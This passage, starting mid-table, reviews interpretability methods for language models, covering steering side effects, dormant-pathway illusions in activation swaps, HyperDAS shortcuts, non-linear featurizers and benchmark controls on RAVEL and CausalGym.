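| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
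| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering moved the intended concept in the right direction but usually moved others too. The sum in the formula covers seven to nine other values, so a selectivity of 0.29 means the average side effect was roughly 40 to 50% as large as the intended effect. These side effects had not shown up in the correlation-based measures.

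Raising the correlation in the autoencoder's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not make steering consistently less selective. Average selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons. The correlation is therefore probably not the main cause of the side effects. But the experiment did not vary the ordinary text that the language models were trained on. The models may associate science with positive sentiment whatever data the autoencoder is trained on.

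Steering two features together had almost exactly the same effect as adding up their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the features don't interfere with each other either. Each feature affects several concepts by itself. The same could happen on RAVEL, where swapping the subspace for country or language can change both answers even if the two subspaces don't overlap. We can only tell whether this happens by checking the model's answers.

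The steering test is harsher than RAVEL's in two ways. It sets a feature to five times its highest value, which is less realistic than copying a value from a real input. It also steers only one feature, although each concept is spread over about ten, so it may miss a combination that would be more selective. The choice of feature doesn't seem to explain the result. When Mueller, Lee and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the output instead of by correlation, the effects grew and selectivity fell slightly.

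Someone who tested only one concept could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. With the shift autoencoder on Gemma, at a correlation of 0.1, the best concept had an independence of 1.67, while the average was 0.50. Someone who steered toward positive sentiment and measured only that would have seen the intended increase, but not the changes in domain, voice or tense.

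## Can a method score well on both counts without finding what the model uses?

A method can score well on both Cause and Isolation without separating any attribute from the others. For example, it could replace Paris's whole vector with Tokyo's when the prompt asks about the target attribute, and do nothing when the prompt asks about anything else. The method that Sun and colleagues developed learned half of this strategy in training, and they had to block it.

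A swap can also change the target through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which inflates Cause. A non-linear featurizer can fit almost any hypothesis about the model, which inflates both scores. Isolation covers only the attributes a benchmark lists, so it doesn't measure damage to anything else.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Swapping activations along a direction changes the answer only if the value along that direction differs between the base and source inputs and changing it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can meet both conditions even if the model doesn't use it. A search over all directions can find one by adding a "disconnected" direction, whose value differs between the inputs but affects nothing, to a "dormant" one, whose value would affect the output but never varies.

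Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The network copies its input x to the output through the third neuron. The first neuron also holds x, but the output does not depend on it. The second is always 0, though changing it would strongly affect the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Another swap uses the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The source minus the base is (4, 0, 4), and its component along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap also produces the source's answer, although the third neuron, which normally carries the signal, still has its base value.

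No input produces (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5), so we can't identify the wrong direction by checking whether a swap produces an unrealistic vector. The isolation score wouldn't identify it either if other attributes used other neurons, because neither swap would disturb them.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to someone. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name through the residual stream, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for name position inside that MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured how much each swap reduced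 the model's preference for the original name. At a reduction of 100%, both names are equally likely, and above that the other name is more likely.

| Swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
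| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction in the MLP is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it maps at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. When Makelov and colleagues removed this part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they removed the part that the three most relevant attention heads do not use, and the direction lost little of its effect. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a direction like this can exist whatever the MLP has learned.

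In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and call these effects ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that removing the disconnected part can make even the right direction look wrong. In the toy network, the part of the third neuron's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, not to 5.

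Wu and colleagues get that figure because they don't rescale the remaining part to length one, although Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires it. With rescaling, the output moves all the way to 5 for both the right direction and the misleading one, because the network has only one output, so what remains of any direction points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction does better than the right one, with an output of 2.6. Either way, the test can't pick out the right direction in the toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion, though not their figure.

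Their other objections concern the experiments. GPT-2 solves the name task about 92% of the time, and the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, so they read the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that an effect of this size matters, because models often spread a signal over several components, and three components with effects this large would together change the answer. Still, a direction that flips 4.2% of answers would get a very low Cause score on RAVEL, so it would not be mistaken for a success there.

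A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, found MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that often changed the answer. But they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and they call for separate training and test examples. So neither experiment shows a dormant pathway that both works on new inputs and changes most answers.

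RAVEL is less exposed to this problem because its swaps take place in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS. The residual stream at a token contains everything the model has computed there so far, so no information from earlier components can bypass the swap at that token. Some risk remains, especially for the large subspaces that DAS often used on RAVEL.

### HyperDAS and the risk of adding information

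In ordinary DAS, the experimenter chooses the token and the method learns one fixed subspace for each attribute. HyperDAS, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, has a second network make both choices for each pair of prompts. Only the layer is fixed. It works in four steps:

1. The second network reads a description of the target, such as "the country of a city". It is a transformer with eight blocks, and each block also attends to the language model's hidden vectors for the base and source prompts, at every layer. The result is a single vector, e.
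2. The network uses e to score every pairing of a base token with a source token. Each base token also has the option of staying as it is.
3. The network computes another vector v from e and uses it to reflect a learned 128-dimensional subspace R′, which gives the subspace to swap:

$$R=R'\left(I-\frac{2vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\right)$$

4. It swaps this subspace between the paired tokens, using the same formula as DAS.

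A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the result is always a subspace that DAS could have used. During training, the pairings in step 2 are soft weights, so one base token can receive a blend of several source tokens. In testing, each token is paired with at most one other token. A training penalty prepares the network for this by discouraging it from pairing one source token with several base tokens.

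The table shows results on Llama3-8B. Disentangle scores are as published, and the other two columns are averages of the published scores for the five entity types.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one network for all types | 72.4 | 91.0 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
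| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network for all types | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

HyperDAS beats multi-task DAS by almost 9 points and improves on both the cause and isolation scores, but training it takes about 2.4 times as much computation. Nearly 80% of the improvement comes from cities and verbs. Its cause scores for Nobel laureates and occupations are slightly lower than those of multi-task DAS.

The second network is powerful enough to get a good Isolation score through a shortcut. If the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the target is latitude, the network can detect from the hidden vectors that the prompt asks for the country, and swap nothing. Sun and colleagues found that it learned to do this. The shortcut guarantees a good Isolation score and removes any pressure to find a subspace that carries latitude but not country.

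They blocked the shortcut by hiding all of the base prompt's vectors from the first mention of the attribute onward. The language model processes text from left to right, so vectors before that point can't contain the word "country", but they can still contain hints. For example, a prompt that begins "People in" is more likely to be about language than about longitude, and the mask would leave the vectors for those two words visible.

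A network can also score well without a sensible choice of tokens, by blending source vectors. Sun and colleagues trained networks for occupations with no pairing penalty, a moderate one and an excessive one. All three reached a Disentangle score of about 94 when the test allowed soft weights. But the network with the excessive penalty had mixed many source vectors into a new one, and it failed completely when each token could have only one partner. Sun and colleagues compare this mixing to steering or editing the model.

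The symmetric version of HyperDAS must choose tokens the same way in base and source prompts, because if a token holds the country, the method should both read the country from that token and write it there. Without this rule, for three-token city names, HyperDAS nearly always read from the last token of the source city but tended to write to the second-last token of the base city. In layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in JSON prompts, where nobody had known attributes to be stored. Such swaps may control the answer without showing where the model keeps the attribute.

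Requiring symmetry reduced HyperDAS's lead over multi-task DAS from 8.7 points to 0.9. Most of the loss came from verbs, where its Cause score fell from 93.0 to 42.3. On cities, the symmetric version did slightly better than the asymmetric one, so HyperDAS's lead there doesn't depend on reading from one place and writing to another.

When a single symmetric network handled all entity types, its interventions rarely changed the model's output, and it scored 12.0 on Cause and 97.6 on Isolation. Its Disentangle score was 54.8, only about five points above the 50 that an intervention that did nothing would score on a model that made no mistakes. Plain DAS had a similar score of 56.5 on new entities in Llama2-7B, although it changed the target four times as often.

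### Non-linear featurizers can fit almost anything

A rotation can't always separate two attributes that a more flexible map could separate. That is a reason to try non-linear featurizers, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that flexibility has a price. If the featurizer can be any invertible map, then any algorithm that solves a task counts as a correct description of any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

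- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own hidden vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that vector, compute the value of any variable in the algorithm and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can output a hidden vector that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. This works whether the required answer is a changed one or the original, so such a map would pass tests of both cause and isolation.

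Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned even for networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn this task. With an eight-layer non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect for the largest model at every stage of training, including before training, when its weights were random. Randomly initialized models of every other size also reached 100%.

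Linear maps followed the real performance of the largest model much more closely, and approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. This is the best argument for restricting DAS to rotations. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal justification. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

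The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low. The map was apparently fitted to particular names rather than to a general rule about their order.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* attributes the winning methods' gains over DAS in the MIB-based competition to low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful about crediting the non-linearity, but the two winning methods look far less flexible than an eight-layer map. The tanh in the "orthogonal" method acts on each feature separately. If the method's inverse undoes tanh exactly, swapping features after tanh has the same effect as swapping them before, and the method makes the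 same kind of swap as DAS. Its advantage would then have to come from the size of the subspace or from easier training. The extra network in the "non-linear" method didn't raise its scores.

Where the swap is made also matters. A vector swapped in at the last token of the city's name has to work for every question that might follow. By the last token of the prompt, the model has already read the question, so a flexible map could overwrite the answer when the question is about the target. MIB allows swaps at both places. Training the same featurizers on a randomly initialized Llama would show how much of their accuracy the featurizers can produce on their own.

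### Damage outside the listed attributes

The isolation score is an average over only a few attributes. RAVEL checks five other attributes for a city and three for a verb, MIB checks two for a city, and Sun and colleagues' verb test checks one. If swapping the continent also changed the model's answers about the city's population, currency or climate, none of these tests would detect it.

The gap is probably widest for the methods with the highest Isolation scores. Multi-task DAS learns to preserve the same attributes that the test checks. In the two-dimensional example, training pushes the swapped directions away from the read-outs of the listed attributes, but not away from other read-outs. An Isolation score of 88 for multi-task DAS is therefore weaker evidence about unlisted attributes than the same score would be for plain DAS, which doesn't train on isolation.

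RAVEL already contains the data for a better test. A researcher could train a continent feature to preserve country, language, latitude and longitude, but not time zone, and then check whether it preserves time zone anyway. Time zone is a hard case because it depends on the continent, so it would be best to repeat the test, leaving out a different attribute each time. If the features preserved the omitted attributes nearly as well as the others, it would be reasonable to expect the same for attributes that RAVEL doesn't include.

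Isolation can miss damage even to listed attributes, because it only checks the model's answer. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the odds normally favored the right name by about 33 to 1. Swapping the MLP direction reduced the log odds by 46.7% on average, enough to lower odds of 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, but it changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. A continent swap could likewise make "French" much less likely and still get a perfect isolation score.

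No benchmark can test everything a model knows about Paris. Small features limit untested side effects somewhat, since swapping fewer dimensions tends to change every read-out less. A broader check would make the swap in ordinary sentences about the city and measure how much the model's predictions change. RAVEL's Wikipedia sentences would work for this, although RAVEL currently uses them only as source inputs.

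### Arbitrary labels

If a method can make a model follow a rule that the model never learned, its success on a real variable is less impressive. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used this idea to test seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is". The source input has "authors" instead of "author", and a successful swap makes the model continue with "are". Each method may swap only one direction.

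Arora and colleagues measured the effect of a swap by how far it moved the odds from the base's answer toward the source's. DAS had by far the largest effect, but it could also make the model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. So they added control tasks with arbitrary labels and calculated a second score, selectivity, that adjusts for a method's performance on them. The table compares DAS with a linear probe and with the difference in means, which subtracts the average vector for one class from the average for the other. Scores are comparable only within each measure.

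| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has the largest effect at every model size. However, the probe is more selective than DAS in models with at least 160 million parameters, and so is the difference in means in models with at least 1.4 billion. Much of DAS's lead in effect size on the larger models therefore reflects its ability to change outputs in general.

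This control tests only Cause, because it doesn't check whether swapping grammatical number also changes anything else. A version for RAVEL could assign each city a random word and train DAS to make the model give Tokyo's word for Paris. The Cause score on random words would be a baseline for the Cause score on continents.

### New entities and new contexts

Testing on new inputs reveals memorization, as it did for Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps. RAVEL's Entity setting is a stricter test than its Context setting because it uses entities that were not seen in training. Nearly all of HyperDAS's test entities also appeared in training, so its scores don't show whether it would pass the stricter test. This check matters most for its verb scores, 93.0 on Cause and 98.9 on Isolation, because past tenses were especially hard to transfer to new verbs on Llama2-7B.

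Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every problem, though. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still had its effect. A dormant pathway can work just as well on new inputs, so a better control is to swap the whole component or give it random weights.

### Finding the inputs on which a feature works

The method of Li and colleagues looks for large groups of inputs linked by successful swaps. It works well on a task in which Gemma-2-2B reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by remembering the position of the right statement. Swaps succeeded for only 24% of pairs overall, but they worked reliably among questions about the first three statements and the last one. The failures mostly involved the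 six in between. A classifier then used sparse autoencoder features to predict which new inputs belonged to the group where swaps worked, and 98% of swaps succeeded on the inputs it selected. The hypothesis is therefore right for part of the input space, which a single average would have hidden.

Li and colleagues' result on RAVEL is harder to interpret. They trained multi-task DAS to find a language feature for cities in Llama-3.1-8B, but its accuracy on held-out data was only 14.3%. The good groups consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, with about 98% accuracy within each language. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated the language feature only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

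A simpler possibility is that the groups are just the two most common languages in the data, found by a feature that hardly changes the language. A swap between two English-speaking cities succeeds even if it does nothing, because both cities already have the same language. About 10% of all pairs were linked, which is close to the share of city pairs with the same language, about 11% by the earlier estimate from MIB. Either way, the feature preserves other attributes better than it carries language, and its Isolation score alone would not reveal this. Leaving out pairs that share a language before drawing the links would show whether the feature works for any cities.
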